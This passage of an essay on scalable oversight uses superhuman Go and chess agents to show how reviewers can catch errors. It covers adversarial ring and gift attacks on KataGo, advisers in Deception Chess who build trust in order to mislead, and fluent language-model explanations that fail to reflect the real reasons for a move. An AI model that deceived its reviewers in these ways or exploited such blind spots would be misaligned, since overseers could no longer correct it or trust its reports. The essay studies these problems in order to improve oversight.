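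The same puzzles suggest a check that requires no decoding. In 97% of them, the network's value function rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. A query rule could search for every position where the action ranker and the value function disagree in this way. It would be a suspicion rule, because the value function may be the one that is wrong. It would save reviewers time only if such disagreements are uncommon in ordinary play.

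## Telling an error from a strong move the reviewer does not understand

A suspicion rule can flag a move, but a person still has to decide whether the move is bad. When the agent is a superhuman chess or Go program, the reviewer can reject a good move because it looks bad, or accept a bad move because the agent is so rarely wrong. Reviewers who try harder to avoid one of these mistakes will make more of the other unless they also learn something new.

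### Why most objections are false alarms

Suppose a superhuman agent makes 1,000 moves, of which 10 are errors. A careful reviewer objects to 8 of the errors and to 99 of the 990 sound moves, a false alarm rate of only 10%. Of the reviewer's 107 objections, about 7.5% are correct.

Write e for the share of moves that are errors, d for the share of errors the reviewer objects to, and f for the share of sound moves the reviewer objects to. Then

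share of objections that are correct = e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

If a weaker agent made 200 errors in 1,000 moves, the same reviewer would raise 160 correct objections and 80 false alarms, so two thirds of the objections would be correct. The reviewer is just as skilled when examining the stronger agent, but there are far fewer errors to find.

The reviewer could object to at most 8 of the 990 sound moves and still be right in half of their objections to the stronger agent. That is realistic when the reviewer objects that a prediction breaks a rule, but much less so when the reviewer only thinks a move is poor. Precision was low even in the Tug of War experiment, where every tree contained five faults.

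A second opinion helps if it is independent. Two such reviewers judging independently would both object to about 6 of the errors and 10 of the sound moves, and 39% of their shared objections would be correct. But players learn from the same books and teachers, so an unconventional good move is likely to look wrong to both.

A reviewer who accepts every move gives the right verdict on 990 of the 1,000 moves, while the careful reviewer is right about 899. Grading reviewers by overall accuracy will therefore encourage them to defer to the agent and find no errors.

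The careful reviewer's objections are still useful as a list of moves to test. If an independent test takes ten minutes per move, testing all 1,000 moves would take about 167 hours. Testing only the 107 that the reviewer questioned would take about 18 hours and could still catch 8 of the 10 errors.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, whom Google's page about the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), describes as the best Go player of the previous decade. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, according to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls the move an exceptionally strong and novel idea, and uses it as the main example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked.

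The Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* reported reactions from just after that game. Lee said he was speechless, had never felt that he was leading, and thought AlphaGo had played a "near perfect game". Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, mentioned "quite beautiful moves", but he was passing on the commentators' opinion. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, had hoped for more advanced play than in AlphaGo's games the previous October, and said this game was indeed different.

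These remarks are about the game as a whole, and the speakers already knew that AlphaGo had won. A reviewer who stops at move 37 doesn't know the result. If the move surprises the best players in the world, a weaker reviewer who applies ordinary Go principles correctly may well call it a mistake.

Winning the game doesn't prove that the move was good either. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which people called brilliant. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond studied the game carefully and became convinced that the move didn't work. It nevertheless led AlphaGo to make a fatal mistake, which DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the next day. A reviewer who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo should always get the benefit of the doubt would have had no reason to question that mistake.

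By the fifth game, even a move that looked wrong was being treated as possibly good. According to Google's page, an early AlphaGo move in that game looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. Google owned the program and had an interest in the more favorable reading, but an outsider without a stronger Go program could hardly have shown which reading was right.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

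Reviewers would reject fewer good moves if they understood more of them. Schut and colleagues tested whether four of the world's top chess grandmasters, including former and current world champions, could learn ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't.

The researchers first had to find such ideas inside AlphaZero, whose network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line from the same search tree. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for its numbers after t moves of the worse one. They then looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

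v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible, so that most of them are zero. The weights then measure something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program learn to play similar positions, and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In one example, White has an attack against Black's king, and most players would continue it by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black, but Schut and colleagues say it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

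The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, give each player's score:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
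| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their average score rose from 24% to about 47%. But the tests were short: the percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's improvement a single puzzle. Everyone received the teaching, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from practice or from an easier final set of puzzles. The 2025 paper says only that the results "suggest an improvement", and the earlier version describes one concept that was learned and one that was not.

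Reviewers who look for an agent's errors by asking what they would have played may object to many good moves. The grandmasters chose a different move from AlphaZero in about three quarters of the puzzles before the lessons, and in just over half afterwards. If AlphaZero was right in all of them, a grandmaster who objected to every difference would have raised a false alarm each time. The researchers chose positions where AlphaZero's ideas depart from human ones, so false alarms would be less frequent in ordinary games.

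This study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters learned to agree with the agent more often. That should make them less likely to reject its good moves, but it may not help them catch its bad ones. If AlphaZero had been wrong in some of the puzzles, a perfect student would have learned the error. A study of reviewers would need to include positions where the agent's move is bad and count how often people reject those moves before and after the lessons.

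It is also uncertain how strong a player must be to benefit from such teaching. Schut and colleagues chose champions as the players most likely to grasp the new ideas from examples alone. An amateur might need many more examples, or an explanation in words.

### The groups of stones that KataGo misjudges

KataGo had a weakness that its users overlooked for years. In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo badly misjudges groups that form a closed ring. An opponent can get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and can then surround and capture it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

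A second program, the attacker, found this weakness by training entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network and read the output, but it could not see the numbers inside.

The first successful attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then wrote a rule that blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which discovered the ring. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

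Searching further made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the problem:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 4,096, with the rule against early passing | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Yet the attacker itself loses to human amateurs.

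Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other strong programs.

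Pelrine also applied the idea more widely than the attacking program that had discovered it. The attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, which it hadn't trained against. Pelrine beat Leela Zero while it was using 100,000 simulations per move.

None of this shows that people would have found the weakness by reviewing KataGo's games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to analyse their play since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before their attacker did. A reviewer could check the ring by counting the empty points next to it, but would have little reason to suspect that group, because every position in the search tree is legal, the agent's estimated chance of winning is close to 100%, and the agent has almost always been right before.

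The attacker's own estimates could have given a reviewer reason to check KataGo's. In games the attacker won, its estimated chance of winning changed much more slowly than KataGo's and was less extreme. A reviewer with a second value function, trained on different games, could look for positions where the two value functions disagree and count the stones there.

Lan and colleagues had also made KataGo blunder by adding meaningless stones to the board. Wang and colleagues object that those positions are unrealistic, because the added stones imply that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. Their own attack uses only ordinary play, so the positions in which KataGo blunders can arise in a real game.

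### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a network released in May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations, again by capturing a ring.

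Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developers' own, with more than twice as much of the special training as before. In the second, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. In each case they then trained new attackers against the defended program:

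| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
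| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, reports that after nine rounds the separately trained attacker was almost harmless once KataGo searched 4,096 simulations, and that the December 2023 network lost only 27% of its games to the ring attack at 65,536 simulations. But a new attacker beat every defended program at some superhuman or near-superhuman level of search, often after using a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

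The new rings differ from the old ones in size, location and the stones inside them. These differences are slight to a person and don't make the defence any harder. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer similarly says that two of the apparently new attacks exploit the same weakness. A reviewer who understood one ring could therefore recognise the next, while KataGo needed further training for each variation and still failed on others.

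In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevents it from recapturing. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, includes one that Pelrine won this way when KataGo was limited to a single simulation per move. The attack requires more precision as KataGo searches further, and the site describes it as difficult for people to learn. People can understand the error after seeing it, but few could cause it themselves against KataGo at full strength.

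### Chess fortresses

In chess, people can sometimes recognise an engine's misjudgment of a fortress without help from an attacker. A fortress is a position in which the side with fewer or weaker pieces has arranged them so that the opponent can't break through. An engine may keep reporting a large advantage for the stronger side because it counts the extra material without recognising that the material isn't enough to win.

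*Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of how to make AlphaZero play more creatively, has a good example among its puzzles. Black gives up a rook for a knight and then moves a bishop to the centre. White now has a queen against a bishop and a knight, which is 9 points against 6 by the values beginners learn. But White's queen is trapped near the corner, and Black can capture it on any square it moves to. Every pawn is blocked. White can safely move only the king, which can't break the fortress alone, so the position is a draw.

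A club player can see most of this in a minute by checking the queen's seven possible moves. The same collection has a checkmate that most engines struggle to find because Black can delay it in many ways. A person can see that none of the delays will help, while an engine has to work through them.

These puzzles were chosen because they are hard for engines, so they don't show how common such errors are. But fortresses also arise in serious games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer championship game in which Leela drew from a losing position by building a fortress against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine. Stockfish still rated itself 7 points ahead after searching 11 billion positions. For more than 100 moves, its rating stayed above 3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

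A Leela network rated the chance of a draw in that position at 76%, so an engine could also detect the error. The people who trained that network also wrote the paper, and they chose a game that shows it at its best.

Engines have changed since then. The Stockfish team says that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". Its notes for Stockfish 19, the current version, don't mention fortresses. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates that release to 5 September 2026. Neither set of notes includes a test position, so the older examples may no longer fool the program. Anyone can check by loading the trapped queen into Stockfish 19, using the standard text format for chess positions:

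`4knQ1/8/3p2p1/3P1pP1/3b1P1K/8/8/8 w - - 0 1`

A rating near zero would mean the engine now recognises this fortress, while a large advantage for White that persists as the search deepens would mean it still doesn't.

### How to settle a dispute

When a reviewer and an engine disagree, an exhaustive endgame table gives the most reliable answer. Programmers build these tables by working backwards from every possible checkmate and recording the result of each position with best play, so the tables don't depend on a person's or a network's judgement. But the number of positions grows so fast that the widely used tables stop at seven pieces, including kings and pawns. The position with the trapped queen has eleven pieces, so these tables can't settle it. No similar tables exist for full-sized Go.

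Deeper search covers far more positions and can reverse a verdict about who was wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, the test of how language models evaluate chess, includes a position that Stockfish rated about 6 points better for Black at a search depth of 12. Two language models had given scores that meant a forced checkmate, which seemed greatly exaggerated. At a depth of 18, Stockfish found a forced checkmate in eight moves. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore warns against counting all such scores as errors. The models may have been right by luck, but a reviewer who trusted the shallower search would have marked them wrong.

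A deeper search still relies on the same value function at the end of each line. That is why searching 11 billion positions did not reveal Leela's fortress, and why KataGo kept losing ring-shaped groups even with 10 million simulations per move. A different engine is a better check, but the two engines may not be fully independent. For example, Stockfish 19 learned from positions scored by a strong Leela network, so it may have learned some of Leela's mistakes.

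The remaining option is to play the position out. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a mid-2010s blog post by two computer scientists, shows how this can help even a weak player. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one position, and Alice, who can't judge positions herself, wants to check its recommended move. She makes the program play both sides to the end of the game, first after the recommended move and then after each alternative. If the recommended move loses and an alternative wins, she plays the alternative. The post shows that Alice will then play perfectly, although neither she nor the program could alone.

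The method works because the program judges each position after its error afresh. The proof no longer holds if there are two unrelated errors. The method could fail badly with KataGo, which makes the same error in many positions. If KataGo played both sides of a game with a vulnerable ring of stones, it might never try to capture the ring, and the result would seem to confirm that the ring was safe.

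A reviewer can test a suspected error by playing against the agent themselves. Someone who believes that a chess position is a fortress can defend it against the engine and claim a draw after each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If a club player holds out that long against Stockfish several times, the large advantage the engine reports is probably not real. Pelrine's wins against KataGo are also strong evidence of error, because a weaker player shouldn't be able to win that way unless the agent has made a real mistake.

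Losing to the agent from the disputed position proves much less than beating it would. A reviewer who doubted move 37, took over Lee Sedol's side and lost to AlphaGo would have learned only that AlphaGo was the better player.

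## Checking explanations written in words

A chess engine supports its choice of move with a number and a line of further moves. Most players would rather read a few sentences about threats and plans, which a language model can write in seconds. These sentences are much easier to read than a search tree, but they add a new source of error. The explanation may be false even when the agent is right about the move, and a reviewer who finds the error may have learned nothing about the agent's own reasoning.

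A reviewer therefore has to ask three separate questions about an explanation:

- Are its statements about the position true?
- Do they justify the move?
- Do they reflect what produced the move?

A statement may be true but irrelevant to the move, and a sound justification may have played no part in the agent's choice. If the agent relied on a false claim, an accurate report of its reasoning will include that claim. Reviewers hope to find such claims, so a program that always supplies good reasons can hide the agent's faults.

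An explanation in words often comes from a different program, which receives the move but no record of how the agent chose it, so the explanation may not match the agent's actual reasons. Search trees mostly avoid this problem because the planner calculates its move from the tree.

### One comment, claim by claim

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a short chess comment that shows how this works. It is Black's turn in this position:

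`8/pn2Q3/1p1p2pk/2pP2rp/P1P2q2/1NP5/6B1/2R4K b - - 15 47`

White's king is in the corner on h1, with a bishop next to it on g2 and a queen far away on e7. Black has a queen on f4 and a rook on g5. Black moves the queen to h4, giving check. The comment praises this move, and its main claims are roughly these:

| Claim | What can settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If White blocks the check with the bishop on h3, Black takes it with checkmate | A player at the board | True |
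| If White's king goes to g1, Black threatens another check on h2 | A player at the board | Legal, but it loses the queen |
| The queen move is Black's strongest | An engine | True |
| After the king goes to g1, Black is winning | An engine, or a player who finds the right move | True |
| The move is strong because it traps White's exposed king | Neither | Open to argument |

White has only two legal replies to the check, so a patient beginner can verify the first two rows. In the second, White's king takes the unprotected queen. Hebbar and colleagues nevertheless call the comment's claims "factually defensible". Under their checking instructions, a threat counts as real if the threatened move is legal, even when it achieves nothing. A reviewer who wants to know whether Black has a useful threat needs a stricter rule.

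The comment also misses the point of the move. After the king goes to g1, Black's rook takes the bishop on g2 with check. This opens the line between the two queens, but White can't take Black's queen because the white king is in check. If the king takes the rook, Black takes White's queen, and if the king moves to f1, Black checkmates at once. A reviewer who used an engine only to check whether the queen move was good would have accepted the comment.

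The last claim is harder to settle. White loses the queen partly because the alternatives lead to checkmate, so someone could defend the comment by saying that the exposed king is the real reason. An engine gives the value of each move but doesn't rank the reasons for that value. It also can't show whether those reasons led the comment's writer to approve of the move.

### Sending claims to an engine

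Hebbar and colleagues automated this kind of check. They collected 325 positions, each paired with a move, and asked six language models to explain the moves to an intermediate player. One of the six, GPT-5.4, also judged the explanations. It split each explanation into small claims and checked them with Stockfish and a set of board tools, which can look up the piece on a square, list the squares it attacks or play out a sequence of moves. Claims too vague or strategic for the tools to check did not count towards the error rate.

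Four of the models wrote comments both with and without access to similar tools. For 125 of the positions, the researchers also had a list of the ideas that expert commentators had considered important:

| Model | False statements, no tools | False statements, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
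| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

If errors were independent, a GPT-5.4 comment with ten checkable statements would contain no errors about 8% of the time without tools and 38% of the time with tools. A reviewer should therefore expect many of a language model's longer comments to contain at least one false statement, even when the model can consult an engine.

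The tools helped most with judging whether a move was good. Of the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, of which only 5 were bad. Picking 39 moves at random would have included about 6 bad ones. With tools, it criticised all 41 bad moves and only 2 others. But it covered no more of the experts' ideas than it did without them, so judging the moves correctly did not help it find the reasons.

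Four club-level players checked 50 of the claims. They agreed with the judge's verdicts 74.5% of the time on average, and pairs of players agreed with each other 73% to 91% of the time. The choice of sample weakens the 74.5% as evidence for the judge. The researchers deliberately chose a sample in which the judge had rejected 70% of the claims, so a player who rejected every claim would have agreed with the judge 70% of the time.

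The players agreed with 83% to 94% of the judge's rejections but only 14% to 57% of its approvals. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a player's answer of "mostly correct" as a rejection. But the judge also missed real errors. Of 29 claims that all four players had confidently rejected, it missed 21% with its tools and 48% without them.

The four players could see engine analysis, and the study had no independent answer key to check their judgments against. It therefore can't show how well people detect false claims unaided, or how accurate these players were with an engine's help.

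Replacing the players with an ordinary language model would be risky. Hebbar and colleagues took 264 comments in which their judge had found at least half of the statements false. They scored these comments with an earlier method, in which a language model grades each comment as a whole. The model gave 39.8% of them at least four out of five for relevance, even though its instructions included reference commentary and engine analysis.

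### Testing an idea on other positions

An explanation can contain only true statements and still fail to justify the move. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test for this by checking whether the idea offered as a reason also holds in positions the language model has not seen.

They began with 100 positions from master games, each with a best move that kept a modest advantage and a weaker move that lost it. Stockfish played on from both moves, producing two groups of later positions. They gave a language model four positions from each group and asked it to write a motif, a short program that returns "true" for positions after the good move and "false" for positions after the weak one. A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" could separate all eight examples even if the pawn has nothing to do with why one side is better.

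To expose such coincidences, the researchers added a third group. They followed the good move for a while, then had the same player make a later mistake that threw the advantage away. These positions resemble the good ones, so an irrelevant detail will often appear in them too. Each motif faced eight unseen positions from each of the three groups, and its score was

score = the lowest of its three accuracies

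A motif scores zero if it is right about all eight good positions and all eight weak ones but wrong about every position in the third group. This happened to a motif from Claude Opus 5 that required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook.

When Press and Golubev asked eight language models directly for motifs, the average scores ranged from 0.031 to 0.173. They then tried BinProp, a method in which a language model proposes general motifs and a program keeps those that occur noticeably more often among 100,000 winning positions than among 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, occurred in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks the stored motifs that best fit the examples. BinProp raised every model's score, to between 0.174 and 0.296. In Go, the best model's score rose from 0.159 to 0.314.

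These scores are still low. A motif that returned "true" or "false" at random for each position would average about 0.35, because the lowest of three accuracies from random guessing is usually not far below a half. Real motifs are at a disadvantage in this comparison because positions within a group are similar, so a motif tends to be right or wrong about most of them together. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but even the best one doesn't show that a typical BinProp explanation identifies why a move is good.

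Other evidence suggests that higher scores are meaningful. When the researchers built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs, the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

Fifteen titled chess players also chose which of two explanations better explained why a position favoured one side. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players saw the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Nobody asked the players whether either explanation was false.

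Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp looks for differences between the positions that Stockfish's moves lead to, so it would produce the same kind of explanation however Stockfish had calculated those moves.

### When the words fit the wrong move

Testing whether an explanation reflects the decision behind a move is harder, because nobody can read the decision directly. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tests this indirectly by deleting the move's name from the explanation. If the explanation contains the real grounds for the move, a reader should still be able to work out which move it was.

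Language models chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. The main model, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1-mini, could recover its own move 38% to 40% of the time from an explanation edited to remove the move's name. Two other language models did so only 6% to 10% of the time. In a further test on 50 puzzles, one of these recovered the move 4.7% of the time from the board alone and 7.3% with the edited explanation. It recovered the move 68.0% of the time when the explanation still named it, so most of the useful information in the explanation was the move itself.

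Parfenova then measured what explanations do to another language model's preferences. Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move in the 50 puzzles, with different texts placed before its answer. The table shows how often the correct move ranked among its top three, for explanations written in three styles:

| Text supplied with the board | Brief | Calculation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 40% | 36% |
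| The puzzle's own explanation, with hints about the move removed | 36% | 42% | 36% |
| An explanation from a different puzzle | 26% | 22% | 30% |

The borrowed explanations were fluent and used ordinary chess vocabulary, but they described other positions. The drops of 16 and 18 percentage points for the first two styles are probably not due to chance. For the teaching style, the difference was only three puzzles. The puzzle's own explanations made no reliable difference in any style.

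A reviewer who asks a language model to check a move should first give it the position without the explanation, because irrelevant text in the explanation may lead the model to the wrong move.

Familiar chess terms don't guarantee quality either. In rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations revealed its chosen move more often when they used the expected vocabulary (52% against 40%), but the move was correct less often (9.2% against 14.3%).

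These findings all concern models that play chess badly. GPT-4.1-mini chose a legal move only about half the time and found the solution in about 8% of its attempts, so most of its explanations defended a wrong move. A stronger player's explanations might be more informative. Parfenova compared the wording of human and machine explanations but did not ask people to judge whether they were true, so the study can't show whether irrelevant explanations mislead human reviewers in the same way.

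### Explanations from a strong player

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a program that plays far better. It joins a Leela network to a small language model, which learns to interpret the network's internal activity and write about the position.

The researchers improved its explanations by a kind of search in words:

1. QUEEN proposes three promising moves in a position.
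2. It writes an analysis of the position after each move. If one of these analyses recommends a serious mistake, the program starts again from that position.
3. Another language model merges the three analyses into an explanation of the original position, under instructions to add nothing new.
4. The researchers discard the result if Stockfish finds that its expected line of play is worse than the one QUEEN gave originally.
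5. QUEEN trains on the explanations that remain, and the cycle repeats.

After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on the website Lichess. The researchers tested it on 1,000 positions from human games, counting a move as a mistake if it cost at least ten percentage points of winning chances. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade how accurately each model used chess concepts, from 1 to 5:

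| Model | Rating | Recommended move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line | Use of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.94 |

QUEEN was the strongest player of the four but had the lowest score for concepts. In about 30% of positions, it recommended an acceptable move but supported it with a line that contained a mistake. A reviewer who trusted its explanations because its moves were good would often accept bad evidence.

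The concept scores need some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself the highest one. It graded with the help of Stockfish's analysis, but no person checked its grades or judged QUEEN's explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN is weak in this respect, and suggest that the merging step can copy a false concept from an analysis into the explanations that QUEEN later learns from.

One of QUEEN's sample explanations contains an error that a beginner could catch. QUEEN wrote that a black knight on f8 was still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also wrote, correctly, that Black has the bishop pair, meaning both bishops. Players usually regard this as an advantage, but the same text places two white bishops on the board, so the pair gives Black no advantage over White.

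The training explanations summarise analyses that the program carried out. The finished QUEEN writes its explanation in one pass, without separately analysing the later positions it describes, so an explanation that reads like a report of a search may not be one. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN copies Leela's move and then invents reasons for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538. This is good evidence against simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose its own move and invent the reasons. A more direct test would alter a statement in the explanation before QUEEN names its move, and see whether the move changes.

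### Whether people notice false explanations

None of these four papers measures how often people notice that an explanation of an engine's move is false. Related research also appears scarce. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026, covering people, engines and language models. Of these, 63 dealt with choosing a move and only 9 with explanation. Six assessed whether explanations were correct or useful, and five assessed whether they were faithful to the reasoning behind the decision.

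Thirty-eight of the studies examined people's decisions or expertise, and none of them assessed explanations in either way. An experiment on whether people catch false explanations would most naturally belong in this gap. Its absence from the survey doesn't prove that no one has run one, because the survey covers only recent chess research and might not count a study that used people only to grade explanations as a study of people. Ciancarini and Pareschi also did not have a second person classify all the studies independently.

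The survey's categories are too broad to answer all three questions about an explanation. "Correct or useful" combines whether the statements are true with whether they justify the move, and the comment about Black's queen shows how much the two can differ.

An experiment could fill the gap by pairing good and bad moves with true and false explanations:

| | True explanation | False explanation |
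|---|---|---|
| Good move | Accept both | Accept the move, reject the explanation |
| Bad move | Reject the move, accept the explanation | Reject both |

Participants would give separate verdicts on the move and the explanation. If they gave only one, a person who disliked a good move could get credit for catching a false explanation without noticing anything wrong with it. We need the true explanations to measure false alarms, since a participant who rejected everything would catch every false one. Some participants should work without an engine, because a reviewer who can consult a reliable one has less need to judge the text.

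The experiment should also test whether people add anything to automatic checking. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish helping a person from producing a team better than either of its members. Write P for the share of false explanations caught, at the same rate of false alarms. Then

benefit to the person = P(person with tool) − P(person alone)

benefit of the team = P(person with tool) − the higher of P(person alone) and P(tool alone)

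Suppose people working alone catch 50% of false explanations, the tool alone catches 80%, and people using the tool catch 75%. The tool has improved people's catch rate by 25 percentage points, but they still do 5 points worse than the tool alone, perhaps because they overrule its correct warnings when an explanation sounds convincing.

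## Relying on advisers who may be wrong or lying

Language models make false statements about chess by accident, but a reviewer who asks a stronger player or a second program for help may also get advice meant to mislead. A deceptive adviser can tell the truth about nearly every move and lie only when it matters. Honest advisers make mistakes too, so one bad suggestion doesn't prove that an adviser is lying.

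### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a chess experiment to test whether people could use AI systems for safety research without knowing which of their answers to trust. A weak player would face a stronger opponent while taking advice from three people who play better than the weak player. One adviser would want the player to win and the other two would want the player to lose, but the player wouldn't know which was which.

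A volunteer called Zane organised the games online. *Deception Chess* is Zane's account of the first game, in which Zane was also the honest adviser. Zane later wrote that there were only two games, so these informal trials can't establish how often people recognise bad advice.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated roughly 800 to 900 | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, a chess program, roughly 1200 to 1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
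| Advisers | One honest and two deceptive, the strongest rated roughly 1500 to 1600 | One honest and two deceptive, all about 1900 |
| Time limit | 3 hours, about 2.5 used | 3 hours, a little over 2 used |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

The ratings in the first column are Zane's estimates on the US Chess Federation scale. Those in the second come from Chess.com, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

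If the estimates for the first game are right, the standard rating formula gives Alex an expected score of 5% to 15% against Komodo without help. The win is therefore mildly encouraging, but nobody tested Alex against Komodo without advisers.

The most important argument in that game came at move 21, when Alex could put the queen on d5 or d3. The honest adviser favoured d5. Aphyer, one of the deceivers, privately agreed that d5 was best, so he warned Alex that the queen might get trapped there, a danger he thought he had made up, and that the suggestion was probably a plot. The warning led Alex to choose d3. An engine later showed that d3 was the best move and that the queen could have been trapped on d5. The honest adviser's suggestion may have been a losing mistake.

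Komodo then lost the game largely through its own mistakes, giving away a pawn at move 28 and blundering again at move 29. Aphyer had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but the game was over before that could happen. Alex finished 70% confident that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex never identified the honest adviser, but won by concentrating on the moves. The advisers often suggested moves that Alex would not have considered but could recognise as good. Alex also avoided positions that looked risky and gave extra weight to moves that all three advisers supported. Unanimous support is useful because, if one adviser is honest, it always includes that adviser's real opinion. A majority might not include it, since two liars can outvote the honest adviser. But unanimity doesn't help when the honest adviser is wrong. A deceiver suggested White's first big mistake, a pawn push at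 move 17, and nobody objected much.

### Why a good record proves little

Suppose that 10% of an honest adviser's suggestions are bad, compared with 30% of a liar's. Before the game, each of the three advisers has a one in three chance of being the honest one, which is odds of 1 to 2. After ten good suggestions in a row from one adviser, the odds that this adviser is honest become

(1/2) × (0.9/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

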